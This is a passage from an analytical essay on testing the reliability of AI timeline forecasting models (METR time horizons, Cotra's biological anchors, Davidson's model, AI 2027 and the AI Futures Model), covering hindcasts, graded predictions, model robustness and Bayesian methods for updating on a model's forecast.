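Modellers can fairly reply that every model leaves things out, and that an omission matters only if it changes the forecast. A long list of missing factors is therefore a weak objection until someone estimates how much those factors would change it.

One way to do this is to work backwards from a decision. Suppose somebody's plans depend on whether the horizon reaches one month before 2030. The horizon needs 1.25 doublings in the three years from January 2027, so it would miss that date only if the doubling time rose to 878 days, 6.7 times the measured one. The most severe slowdown in the table gives 524 days. Someone who accepts the formula's other premises can therefore ignore slower growth in computation when making this decision.

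If the plans depend on a one-year horizon instead, the answer changes when the doubling time reaches 227 days. A complete stop in computation growth would push the doubling time past that threshold. Computation growth of 1.9-fold a year would give a doubling time of 175 days, and a 60-day wait after each model would give 195 days, so neither would change the answer alone. Together, they would give 261 days, which is enough to change it. Forecasters who test omissions one at a time can therefore miss a combination that matters.

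Methods that agree can also share an omission. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive in three ways, using METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident in them. But all three methods feed into a single model with the same projections of computation and staff, so if those projections are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

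None of this works for a factor nobody has named. The best available way to estimate its effect is to look at how far earlier discoveries moved the forecast dates. For example, the fixes and improvements to the *AI 2027* horizon method moved its median by 27 months.

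## How to tell whether a timeline model is reliable

One sign of a model's reliability is how much corrections have moved its AGI date. A forecaster can also compare the model's predictions with later results, run it from an earlier date, change its inputs or equations, have somebody else rebuild it, and compare it with other models. These tests can expose a bad model, but they can't confirm its AGI date, because AGI hasn't arrived.

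### What forecasters can score in the meantime

Nobody has a track record of correctly predicting when AGI will arrive, and older forecasts help little. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used comparisons with the brain to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks those two forecasts have held up well, but so far they can only be compared with other forecasts.

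Forecasters score a model's intermediate predictions, such as spending, computation, test results and revenue. A good record supports only the parts of the model that produced those predictions. Lifland and Jurkovic could both predict METR's next ten measurements perfectly and still disagree by years about when the superhuman coder will arrive, because Lifland requires a time horizon of 10 years and Jurkovic requires 1.5 months.

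Forecasting skill may not carry over to long-term questions. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on existential risk in which specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, discussed the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially. It was impossible to tell from the two groups' earlier records which one to believe.

The intermediate results also have to measure what they appear to measure. In one test of general knowledge, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking. Someone who correctly predicted scores like these may have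 predicted how hard companies would try to raise them, as well as how capable AI would become.

### METR's trend since March 2025

A model's fit to past data is weak evidence that it is reliable, because its makers could adjust it until it fit. Predicting data that was unavailable when the model was built is a harder test. When Kwa and colleagues published METR's trend in March 2025, the leading system was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 143 days among 2024 systems. The next table projects both rates forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

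| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.1 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Doubling every 143 days | 5.3 hours | 15 hours |
| Reported | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

Faisal reports the last figure secondhand, from METR's newer tasks. The February measurement is firmer. The slower prediction falls below that measurement's 95% confidence interval, and the faster one is at the interval's lower end. The prediction that horizons would keep growing roughly exponentially has held up well, but both predicted rates were too low.

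Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, thought the paper had done well on its most important numbers, a doubling of horizons every six or seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030. The doubling time has barely changed and is now 196 days for the whole period since 2019. But an estimate fitted to seven years of data changes slowly even when recent growth is much faster. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months before Kwa wrote, compared with only 2.4 to 2.8 times if they had doubled every six or seven months. The 2030 date also now looks late, since even at the 196-day rate horizons would reach one month in February 2028.

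### One bad input in Cotra's model

Cotra's biological-anchors model can now be checked against six years of evidence. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computation and that progress would be smooth enough to measure. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of computation were also fairly close.

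Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's later data put the growth at about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. That is an efficiency gain of about 72% a year. Cotra lowered this figure because she thought progress would be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that efficiency grows much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simple improvements.

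Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows by a constant factor of g each year, covering that distance takes roughly 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (the forecast, according to Alexander) | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold (the same, with only algorithms corrected) | 13 | 2033 |
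| 10.7-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 12 | 2032 |

These dates aren't Cotra's own, because her model lets growth slow down and spreads the requirement over many values. The 3.6 figure is also doubtful, because Alexander uses the same number for the measured growth in computation alone. A 2025 update of Davidson's model put the original model's growth rate at about 2.5-fold a year, which would give 2050. With any of these figures, though, correcting the estimate for algorithms brings the date forward by years.

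Critics in 2020 and afterwards argued mostly about the anchors, Cotra's ways of estimating how much computation AGI requires. Some were very strange, such as the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Alexander reports that dropping all but the most plausible anchor hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out. A blogger called nostalgebraist noticed that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper, but mentioned it almost as an aside. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on that forecast than on any other main part of the model.

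A sensitivity test is supposed to catch such problems by changing each input and measuring how far the date moves. It works only if the range tested for each input includes the true value. Cotra gave readers tools for trying other numbers, yet her own distribution put less than a 10% chance on a date as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she had entered important quantities, including algorithmic efficiency, as single values rather than ranges. The spread of her dates therefore left out any uncertainty about those quantities.

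### New inputs for Davidson's model

Davidson's model shared most of Cotra's inputs and had the same problem. John Crox updated the model in 2025 by entering Epoch AI's figures for computation and algorithms and by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5%, Crox calculated that full automation needs 2 × 10³² operations instead of Davidson's 10³⁶.

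| Version | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures only | Late 2034 |
| 2.5% automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and research, and gave a mean date of 2030, with 2026 for an aggressive scenario and 2035 for a conservative one.

The two changes have very different support. Epoch AI's figures come from data on training runs, though its estimate for algorithms is uncertain. The 2.5% alone moves the date further than those figures do, but it is Crox's judgement, based on METR's early tests and interviews with AI researchers, and he acknowledged that it is hard to ground in evidence.

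Alexander finds it encouraging that the corrected model's forecast matches what most people in the field now expect. But the people who expect AGI around 2030 have seen the same growth in computation and algorithms that Crox entered into the model, so some agreement was likely even if the model is wrong. Crox's more specific predictions are a better test. In his aggressive scenario, AI automates every task by the end of 2026. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks, so that combination of settings is wrong. In his central scenario, AI can do half of AI research tasks by the end of 2027.

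### Running a model from an earlier date

In a hindcast, a forecaster runs a model from some past date and compares the output with what happened. A strict hindcast uses only information that people had at the time. A looser one uses the computation and spending that followed as inputs, which separates errors in the equations from errors in the inputs.

Cotra's model fails a hindcast from 2020 with its original inputs because effective compute grew much faster than she expected. Replacing those inputs with the real values necessarily removes that error. No hindcast can test the model's remaining claim, that a certain amount of effective compute produces AGI, until somebody builds AGI or passes that amount without getting it.

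Hindcasts are most useful for finding faults. titotal's backward run of the *AI 2027* model exposed a coding mistake, as described earlier. A good result is weaker evidence, because modellers already know the past when they choose their equations. The AI Futures Project estimates that, by early 2026, METR's horizons had grown at between 0.66 and 1.04 times the pace the project's newer model would have predicted in April 2025 for an *AI 2027*-speed trajectory. That is a respectable result, but the project finished the model in December 2025, after seeing most of that year's measurements.

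### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains an unusual number of predictions that anyone can check. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared them with events. A score of 100% means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. Averaged over categories, the quantitative predictions scored 58% to 66%, and the project's headline figure is 65%.

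That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computation, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The project prefers to average over categories because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computation. That is sensible, but it means the grade depends partly on a judgement about which quantities matter for AGI.

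The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If the 21 months between April 2025 and January 2027 are stretched to fit the observed pace, this process begins in December 2027 at 65% of the scenario's pace, in April 2028 at 58%, and in May 2027 at 84%. This calculation assumes that events will follow the scenario's order, only more slowly. The project expected growth in computation and staff to slow, and after allowing for that it put the process between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

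Some results were ahead of the predictions and others were behind. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, and scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose much more slowly than predicted. Forecasters outside the project made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey from the start of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, when the best was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Using only the benchmark score or only revenue to judge the pace of AI would therefore have given a wrong impression of the other.

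Predictions need to name the exact measurement in advance, including how many attempts a system gets, because otherwise the grader can choose which measurement to use. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The project counts this as a clear miss because the best system, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%, a gain one fifth as large as predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same system 80%, or about three fifths of the predicted gain, and calls the prediction "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82% in September.

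Similarly, METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the *AI 2027* website, which didn't come from the model. The close match with the model run may not last. That run reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks by the end of 2026, and in the autumn even the actual 50% horizon was only about one work week. An accelerating curve is easy to match while it is still nearly flat, so a close match at the end of 2025 was weak evidence about 2026.

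The project found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule, although it admits that some were easy. For instance, AI companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out. The project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but later put the lead at two months at most. In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters graded all these predictions themselves, but they published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes with the first set of grades, so outsiders can dispute the marks.

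### When a better model gives a different date

Replacing the *AI 2027* model with the AI Futures Model made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about three to five years later. With every parameter set to Lifland's median, the older model gave January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031. The project broke down the larger difference as follows.

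| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mainly for the horizon trend | About 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | About 1 year |

Slower-than-expected growth in METR's 80% horizons accounts for only 0.6 years of the first row. Some of the third row may also reflect new information about the industry. Most of the remainder came from rethinking how AI research works, and the project says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

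The second row includes a mistake that no one on the team had noticed. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency grew twice as fast forever, as if ideas never became harder to find. Monte Carlo sampling could not have revealed this, because every run used the same assumption. Under the new model, the chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date is 9%, compared with 50% under the old model.

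A difference of this size directly measures structural uncertainty, the doubt about a date that comes from the choice of equations. It is only one observation, so it doesn't show that the next revision will be as large. The new model includes more of the factors that matter, so it may be more accurate. But it also has more guessed parameters, and its results still depend heavily on the form of the horizon trend. Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings gave a date of 2029 for an automated coder. Replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one moved the date to 2034. Using the exponential trend with the faster recent doubling time of about four months moved it back to 2030.

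Lifland's forecasts show the same influence. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists his median dates for AGI. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved from 2060 to 2031, partly because AI systems did much better on tests than he had expected and partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he did. By November 2025, it had risen to 2035. He attributes this to corrections to the old model, early results from the new one, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

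Corrections to Cotra's and Davidson's models made their dates earlier by a decade or more, while corrections to the *AI 2027* model made its date later. So a reader can't allow for undiscovered mistakes simply by adding a few years to a model's date.

### Having someone else rebuild it

An outsider who rewrites a model's code from its published description can find bugs and places where the description and the code disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that this hardly happens with timeline models. A single person or team usually builds each one, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Cotra's report drew thoughtful reviews, but no competing research programme grew out of it. Crox changed the inputs to Davidson's model but kept its equations, so his update isn't an independent check of the equations.

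titotal's work on *AI 2027* is the best exception so far, and the errors it turned up were large enough to matter. Even so, copying a model faithfully also copies its conceptual mistakes. An outsider who rebuilt the old *AI 2027* model exactly would have reproduced the assumption that ideas never get harder to find. To catch that, someone has to start from the question rather than the code, and build a different model of the same process.

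Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent teams in universities, government and civil society, like those in climate science and economic forecasting. They want the teams to challenge a timeline model's main assumptions, publish sensitivity tests and compare predictions with outcomes, and they think forecasters should be independent of the companies whose future they predict. They concede that if the shortest timelines are right, such teams wouldn't mature in time to be useful.

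### What agreement between models is worth

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that several flawed models can support a conclusion that none could support alone. Every model in population biology simplifies, so a result may come from the simplification rather than from nature. But if models with different simplifications all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result robust, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he used three differently built models to conclude that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

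In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating robustness, the agreement of several models on a result, as evidence that the result is true. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would have to be true. But modellers usually know that all their models are false, so a shared result may come from a shared mistake. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent, since models of the same thing nearly always share assumptions. Levins replied that the shared assumptions need their own support from observation, and that the assumptions that vary must cover the plausible alternatives. Robustness is a useful test under these conditions, but they are hard to meet.

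Current timeline models have a good deal in common.

| Shared element | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms count as extra computation | Cotra, Davidson, GATE, AI Futures Model |
| The brain indicates how much computation AGI needs | Cotra, Davidson's original, GATE |
| AI speeds up AI research | Davidson, GATE, AI Futures Model |
| METR's time horizons | Horizon formula, AI Futures Model |
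| Epoch AI's growth figures | Crox's update, Alexander's correction of Cotra |

All of them also assume that more computation and better algorithms will keep improving AI until it reaches AGI. If that is false, every model in the table gives too early a date, and adding another model of the same kind won't reveal the error.

Averaging several models reduces error less when their errors are shared. Suppose three models each have a typical error of five years. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates has a typical error of 2.9 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 4.7 years, so the second and third models add almost nothing. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the table lists reasons to think it is high.

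Models can also seem to agree because they give similar dates for different events. Crox's update and the AI Futures Model both produce dates around 2030. Crox's date is for AI that can automate the whole economy, while the AI Futures Model, with Lifland's settings, gives late 2030 for automating the coding at one AI company. If Lifland's date is right, Crox's is probably too early. Models can also disagree even when they use the same data, as the horizon formula and the AI Futures Model do.

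Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved the same way. They give specific dates a low rating, which seems right, but their rating of the general shift may be too high. They warn that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks and may make the same errors. People who answer surveys or bet on prediction markets can also read the models' results. The change in measured computation is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AGI.

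Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they differ in the part that is in doubt. The feedback models divide up research differently, but in all of them faster growth in computation or algorithms makes AGI arrive sooner. Every revision so far has shown that the predicted year, unlike this conclusion, depends on the details of the model.

### A checklist for readers

1. Look for a prediction that the modellers published before the result, with a number, a date and a named measurement. Check whether simply extending the trend would have predicted it as well.
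2. Find out who graded it, and whether another grader could reasonably have used a different figure.
3. Find the input that the modellers spent the least time on. Change it by as much as their critics suggest, and see how far the date moves.
4. Replace the main equation with another that fits the data about equally well. If the date moves outside the published range, that range is too narrow.
5. See whether anyone outside the team has rebuilt the model, and how far its last revision moved the date.
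6. If a second model agrees, confirm that it dates the same event, and cross out the data and assumptions that the two share. Only what is left counts as a second opinion.

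## How far to change one's mind because of a model

A reader who has checked a timeline model will usually trust it partly. If the model gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, the reader's own probability should move some of the way towards 40%. There are two standard ways to work out how far.

### Averaging over whether the model is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, began with a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw is surely higher than one in a billion. They therefore average over the two possibilities:

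P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

X is the event, and the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and the catastrophe would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the total probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term.

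A sound argument in this sense needn't be true in every detail. Its theory and model have to be accurate enough for the purpose, and its calculations have to be correct. For a timeline model, the four bridging premises have to hold well enough for the computed probability to be about right. If each premise had a 74% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the model would have a 30% chance of being sound. Suppose the reader puts AGI by 2030 at 15% if the model is unsound. This is the fallback, and the answer is

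0.40 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.12 + 0.105 = 22.5%

Ord and colleagues wrote about tiny probabilities, which even a small chance of a flaw can outweigh. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change a figure like 40%, but the formula matters for AGI because the chance of a flaw is much larger. Errors are common even in established fields. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found faults in about 11% of the statistical results. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. These cases don't measure the error rate of timeline models, but they make it hard to justify 95% confidence in a new one.

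The next table shows the answer for other degrees of trust and other fallbacks, with the model's output still at 40%.

| Chance the model is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 15% | Fallback 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.5% | 17.5% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 15.5% | 22.5% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 26% | 30% | 36% |

At a soundness of 0.3, changing the model's output by ten percentage points moves the answer by three points, while the same change to the fallback moves it by seven. A reader who doubts a model should therefore think harder about the fallback than about the model's parameters.

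The fallback has to come from somewhere other than the model. A reader who would have said 15% beforehand might work out 22.5%, then start to feel that 22.5% is about right even if the model is unsound. Using that as the new fallback gives 27.8%, and repeating the step gives 31.4%. Each round brings the answer closer to 40%, however little the reader trusts the model. Writing the fallback down before looking at the model prevents this.

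Some outside estimates are less independent of a model than they look. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes an extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. In December 2025 a reader could have used this extrapolation as an outside estimate to fall back on. But since August 2026 revenue extrapolation has been one of the methods that feed the model, so a reader who did the same now would be counting it twice.

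The fallback can also differ from what the reader believed before seeing the model, because it depends on how the model fails. If skill at METR's tasks doesn't carry over to other work, AGI will probably come later than the reader had assumed. If AI is speeding up research more than the model's equations allow, it will probably come sooner. A reader who considers these two failures equally likely, and puts AGI by 2030 at 8% in the first case and 22% in the second, has a fallback of 15%.

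### Treating the output as evidence

The formula treats every model as either sound or unsound, though many are partly right. Another approach avoids this split by treating a model's output like the opinion of an expert whose skill is uncertain. In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed treating an expert's opinion as data and asking how likely the expert would have been to give it in each possible case. In 1979 Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown applied similar reasoning to probability judgements that contradict one another, treating each as a measurement with some error.

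The calculation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a model like this would give such an early date if AGI were coming by 2030, divided by how often it would if AGI weren't. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is 1.5. A prior probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

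This calculation doesn't use the model's 40%. Someone who moved from 20% to 40% would be treating the output as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.7. Moving from 15% to 22.5%, as in the earlier example, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6.

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for timeline models, since that would take many cases in which AGI did or didn't arrive. But a reader can ask whether an early date would have appeared anyway. Suppose five teams build models independently, and each has a 60% chance of getting an early date if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 40% chance if it isn't. The public hears only that at least one team got an early date. The chance of that is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if AGI is coming by 2030, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.07, so a reader who started at 20% should move only to 21%. If all five teams had published and only one had an early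 date, the results would be evidence against AGI by 2030, and the reader's probability should drop to 7%.

Readers can make the same kind of selection by remembering the most striking of several forecasts. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this problem in the choice of charities. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates are right on average, and this can also happen in informal comparisons. If five unbiased models have independent errors with a standard deviation of five years, the earliest date will be 5.8 years too early on average.

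A modeller can also adjust uncertain parameters, perhaps without noticing, until the date seems reasonable. Ord and colleagues call this tendency to reach the desired answer "expectation bias", and think modellers are especially prone to it when several flawed models are available. A date tuned this way reflects what the modeller already thought. It may still be informative if the modeller knows a lot, but a reader who has already taken the modeller's opinion into account learns nothing new from it.

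If the modeller may have tuned the result, an early date is weaker evidence that AGI is coming soon, but it is still evidence. Suppose an untuned model has a 60% chance of giving an early date if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 40% chance if it isn't, while a tuned model has a 70% chance either way. If there is an even chance that the modeller tuned the result, the chance of an early date is 65% if AGI is coming by 2030 and 55% if it isn't.

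| How the early date came about | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with no selection or tuning | 1.5 | 27% |
| An even chance that the modeller tuned it | 1.18 | 23% |
| At least one of five models gave it | 1.07 | 21% |
| Full tuning to an opinion already counted | 1 | 20% |

A forecaster's opinion can enter a model through its parameters. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo lowered the horizon threshold for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That is a legitimate reason to change an estimate. But someone who moves their own forecast earlier because Opus 4.6 is impressive, and then again because Kokotajlo's date is earlier, is partly counting the same evidence twice.

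### Why a second model may add little

If two independent models each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is 2.25, and a reader who starts at 20% should move to 36%. If the second model is a copy of the first, its ratio is 1, and the reader should stay at the 27% reached after the first model.

Most pairs fall in between. Suppose shared inputs make the second model repeat the first one's answer 80% of the time, and it is independent otherwise. Once the first has given an early date, the second has a 92% chance of giving one too if AGI is coming by 2030, and an 88% chance if it isn't. The second model's likelihood ratio is then only 1.05, which raises the reader's probability from 27% to 28%.

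Ord and colleagues describe a safety argument that deals with this problem well, because each later step covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 analysis argued first that any such black hole would evaporate, and then that a stable one could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge, which is unlikely under current physics. Finally, it showed that fast-growing black holes of this kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

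One timeline model supports another only if it would still be believable if the other's weakest premise were false. Timeline models rarely meet this condition because they share so many inputs.

### Giving less weight to rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that the rougher an estimate is, the closer one should stay to one's prior. One of his examples is the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate, which in effect starts each beer with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66 out of 5. Three five-star reviews raise a beer only to 3.97, while a hundred raise it to 4.88.

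For a timeline, the prior replaces the average beer, and the size of the model's error replaces the number of reviews. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the prior's date and the model's date, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. The next table applies the rule to a prior centred on 2045 and a model that gives 2030.

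| Standard deviation of the model's error | Prior uncertain by 10 years | Prior uncertain by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2033 | 2031 |
| 10 years | Mid-2037 | 2033 |
| 20 years | 2042 | Mid-2037 |

The error in the first column has to include faults in the model's equations. A reader who instead uses the spread of the Monte Carlo runs, which doesn't reflect those faults, will usually give the model too much weight.

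Karnofsky doesn't think people can usually do this calculation for real decisions. The calculation needs a prior, and people can argue endlessly about which past cases belong in it. He would rather state an intuition openly and let others criticise it than use a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. He also admits that an intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

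Karnofsky's formula can produce an answer that neither source supports. Suppose the prior is 2060 and the model gives 2030, each with a standard deviation of five years. The formula gives 2045, with a standard deviation of only three and a half years. But 2045 is three of the original standard deviations from both dates. If the main uncertainty is whether current methods will reach AGI soon or fail and leave a long wait, a date near 2030 or near 2060 is more likely than one in the middle. The sound/unsound formula keeps both possibilities, so it suits this case better.

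Ord and Karnofsky argued about a version of this in the comments under the article. Karnofsky dislikes the practice of assigning a chance that an estimate is completely wrong and otherwise taking it at face value, which he said Ord's paper did. He thinks the discount should grow as an estimate gets rougher or further from the prior. Ord replied that his method is consistent with probability theory but doesn't assume a bell curve, which he considers the wrong shape for such cases. They disagree mainly about how likely extreme outcomes were to begin with, and less about whether to discount a rough estimate.

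The formula can also count the prior twice. A modeller who chooses parameters partly because they give believable dates has already moved the result towards a prior, so a reader with the same prior should apply less than the full correction.

Two people can both arrive at 22.5%, one from a long record of similar events and the other from an untested model. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should hesitate more to act on an estimate when the reasoning behind it is less certain. Even if the 22.5% already allows for that uncertainty, the second person should expect new evidence to change the number more, which is a reason to put off decisions that are hard to reverse. Recent forecasts have indeed changed a great deal.

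### What Lifland and Kokotajlo did

In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the AI Futures Model with their own parameter values and then adjusted the result. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. The post doesn't label these dates with a milestone, but the context indicates that they refer to the automated coder rather than AGI.

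Lifland drew on his experience with the *AI 2027* model when deciding how much to allow for unknown mistakes. With his settings, that model gave a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller allowance for the new model because his team had tested it more thoroughly.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. This clashed with the model, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The clash is some evidence that he hadn't simply tuned the parameters to match what he already believed. He didn't trust the model very much, but he trusted no other single method more. He kept its median and made both early and late dates more likely, leaving a 6% chance that AGI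 still wouldn't exist in 2050.

The two forecasters then moved their dates for the automated coder earlier, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported in August.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Lifland's 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Not given |
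| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The April change came mainly from METR's new measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The August dates explicitly assume progress as fast as technically feasible, so a small part of the later change may come from stating that condition.

A bigger change came on 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI is now progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the team's model-based ones, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The whole team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Since the automated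 coder comes before the superhuman researcher in their model, Lifland's date for the coder has moved in under three months from 2030 to 2027 or earlier.

The team made this update partly by filtering the AI Futures Model's simulated runs. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date became later because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the remaining runs. Filtering is a good way to use new evidence if the model's equations are right. Otherwise, the few runs that match the evidence may do so for the wrong reasons.

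A surprise of this kind should also make a reader trust the model less. Take someone who thought it 30% likely to be sound and who, with the model set aside, would have given such a speed-up a 12% chance. Using 4% for the model, the chance that it is sound falls to

0.3 × 0.04 / (0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 12.5%

The drop would be smaller if METR has overestimated the speed-up, which is quite possible given the wide range around its estimate. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

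They also used several simpler methods, most of which put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates from the recent rate of progress, another from how much Anthropic's employees say AI helps them, and a third from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Much of the data for these methods comes from Anthropic, so if the company's recent acceleration turns out to be temporary, several of the dates will be too early.

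In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also asks why those people needed the report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months. Someone who already believed the companies should change their mind less than someone who had dismissed their statements as marketing. The report is still evidence for both, because outsiders examined internal data, but it isn't entirely independent of what Anthropic had already said.

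### Whether doubt should make the date later

Lifland allowed for unknown mistakes by moving his median later, while Kokotajlo kept his median and widened the range. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt about an argument generally increases uncertainty without making the event more likely. Their correction raises the probability only because their starting figure is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher.

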